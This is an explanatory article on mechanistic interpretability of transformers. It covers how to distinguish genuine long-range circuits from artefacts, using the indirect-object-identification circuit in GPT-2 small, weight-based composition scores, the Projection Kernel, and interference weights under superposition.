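# Distinguishing genuine circuits from artefacts in analyses of neural network internal connections

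## What a circuit across distant layers is, and what would make one an artefact

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers try to explain a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, by finding a circuit, which is a small set of internal components and connections that they claim produces the behaviour. Many proposed circuits join components several layers apart. Such long-range connections are very easy to find in transformers, the architecture behind almost all current language models, because each layer adds its output to a shared running vector from which every later layer takes its input. Some of the connections an analysis finds are steps in the network's computation, while others are artefacts of the architecture or the method of analysis and don't reflect how the network computes. Telling the two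 apart depends on what a researcher means by calling a connection "real", which can be any of at least seven different claims.

### The transformer and its residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Much circuit research still uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its vectors have 768 numbers each and pass through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network with a single hidden layer.

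Attention heads move information between token positions. A head computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at each position up to that point. It gives a high weight, or "attends", to positions whose keys match the query well. It then computes a value from each position, mixes the values in proportion to the weights and outputs the result at the current position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stressed the clean separation between the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, and the value and output weights, which determine what it moves. An MLP transforms the vector at each position independently of the others.

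Heads and MLPs do not replace the vector they work on. They add to it. If h(l) is the vector at some position on entering layer l, a(l) the sum of that layer's head outputs there and m(l) the output of its MLP, which acts after the heads, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l).

The running vector h is the residual stream. A component "reads" from the stream when it takes input from it and "writes" to the stream when it adds output to it. That output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by writing its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

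Before a component reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their overall size. Elhage and colleagues fold this into the neighbouring weights, except for a scaling factor that varies with the input. That factor depends on everything in the stream, so what the other components have written changes the size of one component's contribution when a later component reads it.

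### Why every layer connects to every later one

Substituting the update rule into itself gives each component's input as a plain sum. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write it as

y(i) = f(i)[ y(0) + y(1) + … + y(i−1) ],

where y(0) is the initial embedding, f(i) the computation of the i-th block and y(i) its output. Every earlier output appears in the bracket in its original form. What a head in layer 3 writes is still there for a head in layer 9, whatever the layers between have added. An analyst can therefore draw an edge, a connection from the output of one component to the input of a later one, between any two components in different layers.

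The number of such edges depends on how finely one divides the model. If each of the 12 attention blocks and 12 MLPs in GPT-2 small is a single unit, then with the embedding and the output there are 26 nodes in sequence and 325 pairs. Splitting the attention blocks into heads, which cannot read from others in their own layer, raises the count to 11,611. Most researchers give each head three incoming edges per source, because queries, keys and values are separate inputs, and this brings the total to 32,491. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) rounds this to 32,000, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives only the order of magnitude, 10^4. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts a separate copy of each component at every token position, which gives about 593,000 edges for one set of short prompts and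 more than 25 million for Llama-3-8B on the same kind of prompt.

In the 32,491-edge graph, about five in six edges skip at least one whole layer. Conmy and colleagues left all of these out when they drew the graph, presumably to keep the drawing readable. The circuits found in the graph are far smaller. For the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, their automated search kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already identified.

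These edges depend partly on how we choose to represent the model. The program that runs a transformer stores only the running sum, and as Conmy and colleagues note, more than one graph can be faithful to the model's computation. The choice of graph determines which interactions count as direct. To cut edges one at a time, Bhaskar and colleagues had to alter the model so that it kept every past output in a list and computed a separate sum for each reader. The decomposition is exact, but an edge in this graph shows only that one component could affect another.

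An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one. Models appear to handle this through superposition, which means they store more features than there are dimensions, so the features overlap. A feature here is a direction in the activations that stands for one recognisable property of the input, such as "this name has occurred before". Because of the overlap, the product of what one component writes and what another reads, called a virtual weight, will usually be nonzero whether or not the model uses the connection.

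To find out which components matter, researchers ablate them, which means replacing a component's output with zero, its average over some set of inputs, or its value on a different input. They can also ablate a single edge by changing what one reader receives from one writer. A circuit is faithful to the extent that it reproduces the full model's behaviour on a task after everything outside it has been ablated. Some definitions of a circuit include this test. For example, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes finding a circuit as searching for a minimal subgraph that keeps performance within a chosen margin. Because this condition concerns only the output, meeting it does not show that the subgraph reaches the output by the same steps as the full model.

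### The running example: indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit that later work has used most often as a test case. It is now an old example, from GPT-2 small, which was already far smaller than the leading models of the time, but few other circuits have been studied as closely. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI): given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". On 100,000 prompts generated from a set of templates, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The average difference between the two logits, called the logit difference, was 3.56.

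One way to solve the task is to find all the names, drop any that occurs twice and output what remains. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes, carry out something like this procedure. Three of those heads, which form a chain, are enough for the discussion here. A head's name gives its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 3.0 is the first head of the fourth layer.

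- Head 3.0, a duplicate-token head, acts at the second "John". It attends to the first "John" and writes a signal about where that earlier occurrence stands.
- Head 7.9, an S-inhibition head (S for the subject, John), acts at the final "to". It attends to the second "John" and carries the signal over to the end of the sentence.
- Head 9.9, a name-mover head, also acts at the final "to". The signal enters its query and lowers its attention to "John", so that it attends mostly to "Mary" and copies that name towards the output.

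Neither connection joins neighbouring layers. With all heads outside the circuit set to their average outputs, the circuit's 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference. If the model works by detecting duplicate names, repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence should confuse it. With that sentence added, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that somebody could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit. They also left the MLPs intact in these tests. Removing almost any single MLP did little harm, but removing all of them after the first layer left the model unable to do the task.

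### Seven claims in one sentence

Suppose a paper reports that the connection from 7.9 to 9.9 is real. It could mean any of the following.

1. A path from 7.9 to 9.9 exists in the architecture.
2. The weights along the path are large, so that what 7.9 writes overlaps strongly with what 9.9 reads.
3. Information about the same thing, here the position of the first "John", is present at both ends.
4. 9.9 reads that information: its attention would change if the information changed.
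5. The reading is direct, from the residual stream, with no component in between relaying it.
6. The reading changes the model's behaviour on real inputs.
7. The connection is specific to that behaviour.

The architecture provides a path between this pair, as it does for thousands of others. Each of the remaining claims needs its own evidence, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next. In most of the cases that matter, an artefact is a connection with good evidence of a path, a large weight or a correlation, from which a reader concludes something false about how the model computes. The same connection can therefore be an accurate description of the weights and still be an artefact in an explanation of some behaviour.

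Definitions in the literature do not always distinguish the claim that a signal passes between two components from the claim that disrupting the connection changes a metric. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) defines an edge as the flow of a signal from one internal object to another, but describes circuit discovery as keeping the edges whose disruption degrades a chosen metric. A signal can flow without affecting the metric, and disrupting an edge can change the metric for reasons that have little to do with the signal, for instance by putting the later component in a state that no real input produces.

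The IOI circuit shows that large weights can be a poor guide to behaviour. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tried to recover the circuit's connections from the weights alone, using a composition score, which measures how strongly one head's output weights line up with another's input weights. On the full weight matrices, pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably outscore random pairs. The signal became much clearer when they split each head's matrix into 64 simple pieces and scored each piece separately. They then searched all earlier layers for pieces that line up with the query and key weights of head 9.9. The strongest match belonged to head 8.3, which is not one of the S-inhibition heads.

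The match between heads 8.3 and 9.9 has almost no effect on IOI prompts. Merullo and colleagues measured inhibition as the attention that 9.9 pays to the right name minus the attention it pays to the first occurrence of the wrong one. Deleting the best-matching piece of an S-inhibition head generally cut this score by 7 to 14%, although the effect was weak for head 7.3. Deleting the piece of 8.3 changed the score by less than 0.01. Adding the top connection by weight to the IOI circuit would therefore have added an artefact. It would also be wrong to call the 8.3 connection meaningless. Head 8.3 attends to nouns that suit the current verb, such as "book" after "reading", and Merullo and colleagues suspect that it steers 9.9 towards relevant words in ordinary text. Their evidence for this is thin. Adding a greatly enlarged copy of 8.3's output raised 9.9's attention to the word in question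 from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect was inconsistent across examples.

Finding the same information in two heads also doesn't show that one supplied it to the other. The output of 7.9 depends on the position of the first "John", and 3.0 attends to that position. But the induction heads in the same circuit, which attend to the token just after the first "John", could supply the position equally well, and it would appear in the outputs of both 3.0 and 7.9 whichever source 7.9 used. Wang and colleagues intervened on what 3.0 sends to the S-inhibition heads as a group, which lowered the logit difference. This supports a connection from 3.0 to the group but doesn't single out 7.9. Merullo and colleagues provide more specific evidence, having found that two pieces of 3.0 line up with the relevant piece of 7.9 far better than any of the others do. Neither result is strong evidence alone,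 but together they make a fair case for a connection from 3.0 to 7.9.

To test whether 9.9 reads the signal, Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of an S-inhibition head with a vector along the single direction that its best-matching piece can write. By changing the vector's length and sign, they could move the attention of 9.9 from one name to the other, which they could not do with random heads or with other pieces. This shows that 9.9 is sensitive to the direction, but not that it relies on the direction in normal operation, because a hand-made vector may be larger than anything the S-inhibition head ever writes. So they also swapped the content of these directions between pairs of nearly identical real prompts. The swap removed 97.5% of the logit difference but flipped the model's answer in only 35% of cases.

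The word "direct" can mislead here. Wang and colleagues traced their connections by path patching, which changes what one component sends to another along chosen routes only. They defined a direct path as one that passes through no other attention head, so routes through MLPs stayed open. Four MLPs lie between heads 3.0 and 7.9, and any of them could have transformed the signal. The task also fails without the MLPs. Wang and colleagues say all this plainly, but a reader who takes "direct" to mean "through the residual stream alone" will conclude more than the experiment showed.

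An effect on behaviour seems to be the strongest evidence that a component matters, but the absence of an effect doesn't show that the component is unimportant. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the main name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying. Someone who judged head 9.9 by that small drop would have discarded a component that does much of the copying in the intact model.

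Circuit papers also tend to imply that a circuit is specific to its task by naming it after the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this specificity on six tasks, including IOI, in five more recent models. They built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks and set them to zero. For most tasks this lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size and make-up, so the circuits passed a standard test of importance. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing a different task's circuit. With a second method of scoring components, the gap was 5.4 points. When they built the circuits from individual MLP neurons instead, the gap grew to between 27 and 29 points, though for IOI removing the neurons made no difference. These results do not bear directly on the chain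 from 3.0 to 9.9, because Li and Subramani removed components rather than single edges, and their circuits contained many MLP blocks, while the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains none.

Merullo and colleagues studied GPT-2 small itself and found that, on ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads are most active in lists and other places where the next word should not repeat an earlier one. The same heads are active when the model has to name the one item missing from the second of two lists. Setting their output by hand, according to which item was the right answer, raised accuracy with three items from 64% to 86%. There is thus good evidence that the model uses the connection from 7.9 to 9.9, which is probably a general mechanism for skipping items already mentioned rather than one specific to IOI prompts.

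## Reading head-to-head connections from weights, and how much overlap chance gives

Experiments on prompts can reveal only the connections that those prompts use. The weights are the same for every input, so in principle an analyst could read all the head-to-head connections from them without running the model. But any two heads in a 768-dimensional stream overlap to some extent, so a score calculated from weights means little until we know what two unrelated heads would score.

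### Query-, key- and value-composition

Each head in GPT-2 small has four weight matrices. The query, key and value matrices (W_Q, W_K and W_V) each reduce the residual stream's 768 numbers to 64, and the output matrix W_O turns 64 numbers back into 768. Elhage and colleagues multiply these matrices in pairs. The product W_OV = W_O W_V gives what a head writes when it attends to a given vector, and W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K gives the attention score between two vectors. Both products are 768 by 768, but each has rank at most 64.

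An earlier head can feed a later one in three ways:

- In query-composition, the earlier head's output changes the later head's queries, and so what the later head looks for. The connection from 7.9 to 9.9 in the IOI circuit is of this type.
- In key-composition, it changes the keys, and so which positions match. Induction heads depend on this. A previous-token head marks each position with the token that came just before it, and the induction head then looks for a position whose mark equals the current token.
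- In value-composition, it changes the content that the later head moves. The connection from 3.0 to 7.9 is an example. The two heads then act like a single combined head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head.

The composition score measures the size of the virtual weights between the two heads:

score = ‖W′W‖ / (‖W′‖ ‖W‖)

W is the earlier head's W_OV. For query-composition, W′ is the transpose of the later head's W_QK; for key-composition, it is W_QK itself; and for value-composition, it is the later head's W_OV. The bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1.

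### What two unrelated heads would score

The chance level follows from the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple pieces. Each piece picks out the part of the input along one direction v, multiplies it by a number s (the singular value) and outputs the result along another direction u. A head's matrix has at most 64 such pieces. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, use this to rewrite the square of the score, which in simplified notation is

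score² = Σ p′(i) p(j) cos²(v′(i), u(j)),

where p(j) is the square of the j-th singular value divided by the sum of all the squares, and the sum runs over every pairing of pieces. So the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines between the directions the earlier head writes and the directions the later head reads.

The squared cosine between two unrelated directions in d dimensions averages 1/d, because the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 and each has the same average. The weights in the formula also add up to 1, so the squared score of two unrelated heads averages 1/d whatever their singular values. The typical score is therefore near 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 768.

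To correct for chance overlap, Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. In their resulting diagram of a two-layer model without MLPs, the only first-layer head left with connections was a previous-token head, which fed the keys of several second-layer heads. The diagram contained an error because their software had reordered the matrices in the product, a shortcut that is valid for eigenvalues but not for the Frobenius norm. The corrected diagram still has the main connection but shows more composition overall, and two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The original article's remark that most heads compose much less than random matrices predates the fix, so it deserves little weight.

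Subtracting an average also doesn't correct for the spread of chance scores, which depends heavily on the singular values. If one piece dominates each head, the score is roughly the cosine between two single directions, and about one unrelated pair in twenty will score more than double the chance level. If all 64 pieces are equally strong, the score averages over 4,096 squared cosines and typically stays within 1 or 2% of the chance level. A score of 0.07 would be unremarkable in the first case but practically impossible by chance in the second.

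Chance overlap produces more false connections when many head pairs are tested. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of different layers, each with 144 head pairs, for a total of 9,504. Three types of composition bring the number of scores to 28,512. Even if no heads were connected, about 285 of these scores would exceed a threshold that only 1% of scores between unrelated heads exceed. To expect no more than one false connection, an analyst would need a threshold that unrelated heads exceed only once in 28,512 cases, which requires knowing the far tail of the chance distribution as well as its average.

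### Why a high score can mislead

In the GPT-2 small pairs with the highest composition scores, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the first 10 to 100 of the 4,096 terms usually supply most of the total. Two heads can therefore score highly because one strong direction in each happens to line up, even if the heads have little else in common. A real signal may also need only one direction, so the score alone can't distinguish such a signal from a chance alignment.

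The scale of the weights also changes with depth. The norm of W_QK is large in the first layer and falls in later layers, while the norm of W_OV gradually rises. For value-composition, the score tends to be lower where the denominator is larger, with a rank correlation of −0.39. Yamagiwa and colleagues suspect that such changes of scale are one reason the scores are hard to compare between heads. Many of the highest composition scores are between heads that are far apart, for instance for value-composition from layer 1 to layer 11. These scores are weak evidence of long-range connections because they depend so much on scale, though nobody has shown that these connections are false.

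Comparing scores before and after preprocessing is a more direct check. Researchers often simplify a model's weights in ways that leave its outputs exactly the same, so a measure of how the model computes should barely change. Yamagiwa and colleagues drew the 20 highest composition scores of each type as edges, 60 in all, before and after such preprocessing. The edges touched 46 different heads before and 34 after, and the number with at least one end in a head of known function fell from 20 to 9. A good part of the original diagram therefore came from how the weights happened to be written down.

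### Splitting heads into single directions

Merullo and colleagues kept the composition score but applied it to one piece of the earlier head at a time, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m. They picked one known case of each type of composition. For query-composition, a single piece of each S-inhibition head stood out. The best piece of head 8.6, when paired with head 9.9, scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces. For value-composition, the signal was in the two pieces of head 3.0 that line up with head 7.9. This is an older result on two small models and is now mostly of historical interest, though it remains a good example of using weights and interventions together.

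The method did not find a comparable signal for key-composition between previous-token heads and induction heads, probably because this connection has to carry more information. An S-inhibition head only has to indicate which of two names to avoid, and one number is enough. A previous-token head has to pass on which of some 50,000 tokens came before, which would be hard to fit into one or two dimensions. If so, searching for single strong pieces will systematically miss connections that carry more information.

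Splitting each earlier head into 64 pieces also increases the number of scores to search, from 28,512 to about 1.8 million. This matters little for Merullo and colleagues' main results, because they already knew which heads to examine, but it matters more in a search of the whole model. For example, the strong match between heads 8.3 and 9.9 has almost no effect on IOI prompts.

Their best evidence comes from using hand-made vectors to steer head 9.9 from one name to the other. The repeated name came first in half of the 200 test prompts and second in the other half. Pushing the vector one way made 9.9 avoid whichever name came first, and pushing it the other way made it avoid whichever came second. The signal therefore encodes a position in the list rather than a particular name. Adding or removing head 3.0's two-dimensional signal at one of the names also changed which name 9.9 avoided.

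### Comparing whole subspaces

Yamagiwa and colleagues took the opposite approach and discarded the singular values. They compare the 64-dimensional subspace that the earlier head can write to with the 64-dimensional subspace that the later head's queries, keys or values can read from. To do this, one finds the unit vector in each subspace that lies closest to the other subspace. The angle between these two vectors is the first principal angle. One then repeats the search among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until there are 64 angles. The Projection Kernel (PK) is the sum of their squared cosines:

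PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄.

The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular, 64 if they coincide, and k if they share exactly k dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular. It equals the composition score computed with all the singular values set equal, multiplied by 64 and then squared.

The chance level follows from the same argument as before. PK equals a sum of 64² squared cosines between the axes of one subspace and the axes of the other, and each averages 1/768 for random subspaces. The expected value is therefore

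m²/d = 64²/768 ≈ 5.3.

Two unrelated heads overlap by the equivalent of about five dimensions out of 64. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive a normal approximation to the distribution of this overlap, with a standard deviation of 0.11 for GPT-2 small. Nearly all pairs of random subspaces should therefore have an overlap between 5.1 and 5.6.

The overlap between trained heads is well above this range whether or not they communicate. When Yamagiwa and colleagues compared weights of the same type, such as one head's queries with another's, the average PK over all pairs was 7.65, more than 20 standard deviations above chance. No signal can pass from queries to queries, because both only read from the stream, yet of the 16 ways to pair the four types of weights, queries with queries differed most from the random reference. The excess probably reflects directions that many heads read from. Random subspaces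 are therefore too weak a baseline, and exceeding their overlap is not evidence of a connection.

One of the 16 pairings, which matches a later head's output with an earlier head's value weights, can serve as a control from within the trained model. The earlier head runs first, so it can't receive anything from the later one. This pairing came closest to the random reference, but its scores had a noticeably different spread. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against treating the random distribution as a test of significance and recommend building a reference from the observed weights instead.

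PK can also miss connections that use only a few directions. If two heads shared one direction perfectly and were otherwise unrelated, their PK would be about 1 + 63²/767, or 6.2, below the 7.65 average for same-type weights. The connection from 3.0 to 7.9, which Merullo and colleagues located in two directions, is missing from the 20 highest PK scores for value-composition. So PK and the piece-by-piece score are suited to different kinds of connection, and a low value on either doesn't rule a connection out.

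### How the two scores compare

On a two-layer model without MLPs, Yamagiwa and colleagues took the two clearest previous-token heads and the two clearest induction heads. PK for key-composition was high for exactly two pairs, the ones joining each previous-token head to the top induction head. The composition score was high for only one of those pairs and gave larger values to many others. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives independent reason to expect such a connection, because it found that previous-token heads formed before induction heads during the training of a similar model. However, PK did not identify a source for the other induction head, so it may miss some connections.

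In GPT-2 small, PK and the composition score agree closely over all 9,504 head pairs, with rank correlations of 0.89 for query-composition, 0.84 for key-composition and 0.87 for value-composition. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations drop to −0.25, −0.11 and 0.19. Yamagiwa and colleagues conclude that the two measures behave differently for the highest-scoring pairs, where an analyst looks for connections.

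Part of this drop comes from how the pairs were selected. A pair qualifies by scoring highly on either measure, which lets in many pairs with one high score and one middling score. If two normally distributed measures had an overall correlation of 0.87, this selection alone would reduce the correlation among the selected pairs to about 0.2. The real scores may not be normally distributed, but the correlation for value-composition is about what selection alone would produce. The negative correlations for queries and keys are better evidence of a real difference.

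The wiring diagrams show that difference more clearly. Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled 36 of the 144 heads with roles from the IOI circuit and drew the top 20 edges for each type of composition. They did the same with linear CKA and Procrustes similarity, two general-purpose measures of matrix similarity. They also tested how well each measure ranks labelled heads above the others, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.25.

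| Measure | Edges joining two labelled heads, out of 60 | Ranking of labelled heads |
|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 18 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 3 | 0.265 |
| Linear CKA | 22 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 19 | 0.342 |

Of 60 head pairs drawn at random, between three and four on average would join two labelled heads. The composition score found no more than that, while PK found about five times as many. PK's result was also stable under preprocessing, after which it found 17 such edges. Its query edges included several from the S-inhibition head 8.10 to name-mover heads and their backups, and its key edges included several from previous-token heads to induction heads. PK also ranked labelled heads better than the composition score did in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, two other models with fewer than a billion parameters.

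The PK diagram also has a hub that nobody had singled out before, head 4.7. Many earlier heads write to directions that its value weights read, and many later heads have keys that read what it writes. Yamagiwa and colleagues identify it as an identity head, one in which each position attends to itself, so it would take information from the residual stream and put it back at the same position. On random repeated text, head 4.7 gives an average of 36% of its attention to the current position, compared with 97% for head 0.3, the clearest identity head.

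The residual stream already carries everything forward from layer to layer, and a head that copies the stream onto itself will overlap with many writers and readers even if the model would work as well without it. Head 4.7 might be an important relay, but Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated what it contributes from what the stream transmits anyway. Until someone removes the head and measures what changes, "hub" describes only the geometry of its weights.

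### Is agreement with a known circuit enough?

The case for PK rests mainly on the labelled heads, but any measure that favours the late layers will agree with the labels fairly often, because many labelled heads, including all the name movers, are in those layers. In the table, linear CKA placed more edges between labelled heads than PK did. Yamagiwa and colleagues still don't regard it as the better measure, because nearly all of its edges lie in the late layers and it misses connections that involve early heads.

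The ranking test is also less demanding than it seems, because it gives credit for finding labelled heads even if they are paired incorrectly. An edge from a previous-token head straight to a name mover counts as much in a measure's favour as one from an S-inhibition head to a name mover, although only the second belongs to the IOI circuit. A third of the labels don't come from the original IOI circuit. Yamagiwa and colleagues added them based on how the heads attend on random repeated text. This is a reasonable way to find previous-token and induction heads, but it means the test covers general head types more than the circuit Wang and colleagues traced.

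A more basic limitation is that labels from one task cover few of the connections a model might use. An edge reported between two unlabelled heads could be an artefact or a real connection that no one has studied, but the comparison counts it against the method either way. Yamagiwa and colleagues recognise this and suggest testing on more tasks with known circuits. That would help, but it would still favour methods that find the same connections as earlier methods. They also note that both scores leave out the MLPs, and that the approach may not apply directly to recent models in which several heads share the same key and value weights.

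Agreement with the IOI circuit is therefore good evidence that PK is more informative than the raw composition score, but much weaker evidence for any particular new edge. A better test would sample head pairs from the whole range of scores, cut each connection while the model runs on ordinary text, and check whether cutting higher-scoring connections changes the later head more. The test would need many kinds of text, since a model may use a connection on only some of them.

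## Large weights between features that do no work

An attention head does many jobs at once, so even an accurate composition score between two heads doesn't show what information passes between them. Many researchers therefore study the weights between features instead, hoping that a weight between two interpretable features will be interpretable too. Often it isn't, because superposition alone can produce large weights between features that never affect each other in practice.

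### Virtual weights between features

To find features in an MLP, researchers train a transcoder, a wider network that imitates the MLP while only a few of its units are active on any one token. Each unit is a feature. Its encoder vector determines what it reads from the residual stream, and its decoder vector is what it writes back, in proportion to its activation. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed that the direct contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j at the same token is a simple product:

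contribution = a(i) × V(i,j), where V(i,j) = d(i) · e(j).

The activation a(i) depends on the prompt, but the virtual weight V(i,j), which is the dot product of i's decoder vector with j's encoder vector, is the same for every prompt. In some newer transcoders, a feature writes to several later layers, with a decoder vector for each. For these, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, sum the feature's decoder vectors for the layers before the target's and take the dot product of that sum with the target's encoder vector.

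A small example shows why unrelated features end up with weights between them. Suppose a network has to carry three unrelated features through a two-dimensional stream and read each one out separately at the other end. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to its own reader and 0 to the other two. The best the network can do is to spread the directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

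If each reader has the same direction as its feature, the virtual weights are the dot products of the feature vectors. For instance, f₁ · f₂ = 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Every feature now has two weights to unrelated readers, each half as large as its useful weight. No other choice of directions removes them, because the ideal table has rank 3 and any table of weights that passes through two dimensions has rank at most 2. If the diagonal entries stay at 1, the squares of the other entries must average at least 0.25, and the even spacing achieves this minimum. For n features in m dimensions, the minimum average is (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), which approaches 1/m when there are many more features than dimensions. Random directions also have an average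 squared overlap of 1/m, so for a task like this one, training can rearrange the unwanted weights but can't make them much smaller on average than random directions would.

The network can often tolerate these unwanted weights. Suppose each reader ends in a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. When only feature 1 is active, the readers receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5 and output 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When features 2 and 3 are both fully active, each of their readers receives 1 − 0.5 and outputs half the right value. The unwanted weights cause errors only when features are active together, so shrinking the weights between features that are rarely active together would do little to reduce the training loss.

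### Two definitions and a toy model

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied these unwanted weights in small networks at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They ask readers to treat the note as preliminary. They consider two ways of defining an interference weight:

- **By comparison with an ideal weight.** Imagine that every pair of features had a weight of its own, which training could set freely without squeezing it through a narrow stream. Interference is the difference between the observed weight and this ideal one.
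- **By effect on the loss.** The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. A virtual weight is interference if removing it leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it.

The two definitions can give different results. If an ideal weight of 1 comes out as 0.7 in the compressed network, comparison with the ideal gives an interference of −0.3, while under the loss test the whole weight is real. Applying either definition takes a lot of computation, because a model with ten million features has about 10¹⁴ pairs, and each pair would need its own trained weight or its own ablation. Under either definition, an interference weight can still affect the output on unusual inputs, and Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that such weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. An interference weight becomes an artefact when an analyst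 presents it as part of how the network does its job.

Olah and colleagues' simplest toy model passes 100 features through 20 dimensions. They trained it twice from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. They then built a harder version with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which only about 200 of the 16,384 possible connections belong to the task. The real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them. They could not find a setting that kept all the properties they wanted once they had trained the network to convergence. The toy model therefore shows that this overlap can happen, but gives little evidence of how common it is in fully trained networks.

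Another version contained two groups of features that never occurred together. The weights between the groups varied more than the weights within them and included very large negative values. This fits the earlier argument that overlap does little harm when two features are never active at once. Some of the largest weights in a model may therefore connect features that never interact.

Overlap between features can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes how a network can arrange features that tend to occur together so that their overlap strengthens the signal, since the presence of one is evidence for the other. An analyst who labelled every weight between overlapping features as interference would discard useful weights too.

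Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, rebuilt the harder toy model. They reproduced its behaviour reliably only after freezing the weights that compress the features, a change from the original description as they understood it. They then trained a mask that ranks all the virtual weights by how much the network's performance depends on them, testing many weights together instead of one at a time. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, as one would expect if the rest do harm. Their ranking was much better than those from the low-compute scores that Olah and colleagues had compared. Part of this advantage comes from training the mask on the same kind of loss that the test measures, but the result still shows that the low-compute scores can be improved on considerably.

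### Interference in a trained language model

Toy models do not show whether trained language models have such weights or how much they matter. Turner, Wu and Batson investigated this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), using a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out normalisation, so every path through the model is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP with a 4,096-feature transcoder and added a correction term for the difference, so the rewritten model gives exactly the original outputs.

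Rewriting the model as virtual weights expands its 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million, because each pair of endpoints now has its own weight. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens plus 1,024 positions in the text, 5,120 in all. The weights fall into six families:

| Family | What each weight joins | Millions of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → logits | An input to an output token | 21.0 |
| Tokens → features | An input to a transcoder feature | 21.0 |
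| Features → logits | A feature to an output token | 16.8 |
| Tokens → attention → logits | An input moved by a head to an output token | 83.9 |
| Tokens → attention → features | An input moved by a head to a feature | 83.9 |
| Query–key | Two inputs, to set how strongly one attends to the other | 104.9 |

Turner and colleagues adopt the loss-based definition and score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the output probabilities, whether good or bad:

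effectiveness(w) = ½ E[ Var_p(a) ].

Here a is the vector of amounts the weight adds to the logits of the possible next tokens, and p is the vector of probabilities the model gives those tokens. Var_p(a) is the variance of these additions, weighted by token probability, and E is the average over the text. The formula uses a variance because adding the same amount to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged. In matrix form the variance is aᵀFa, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Fisher information matrix, so Turner and colleagues call the score Fisher effectiveness. The score approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the model's outputs with and without the weight. It is measured in nats, like the loss.

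For a weight that affects the logit of a single token j, the formula becomes

½ w² E[ s² p(j)(1 − p(j)) ],

where s is the activation of the source. The factor p(j)(1 − p(j)) is close to zero when the model considers token j almost impossible. Suppose one weight adds 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million, while another adds 0.5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3. The larger weight has an effectiveness of 0.0000045 nats on that prompt, and the smaller has 0.026, almost 6,000 times as much.

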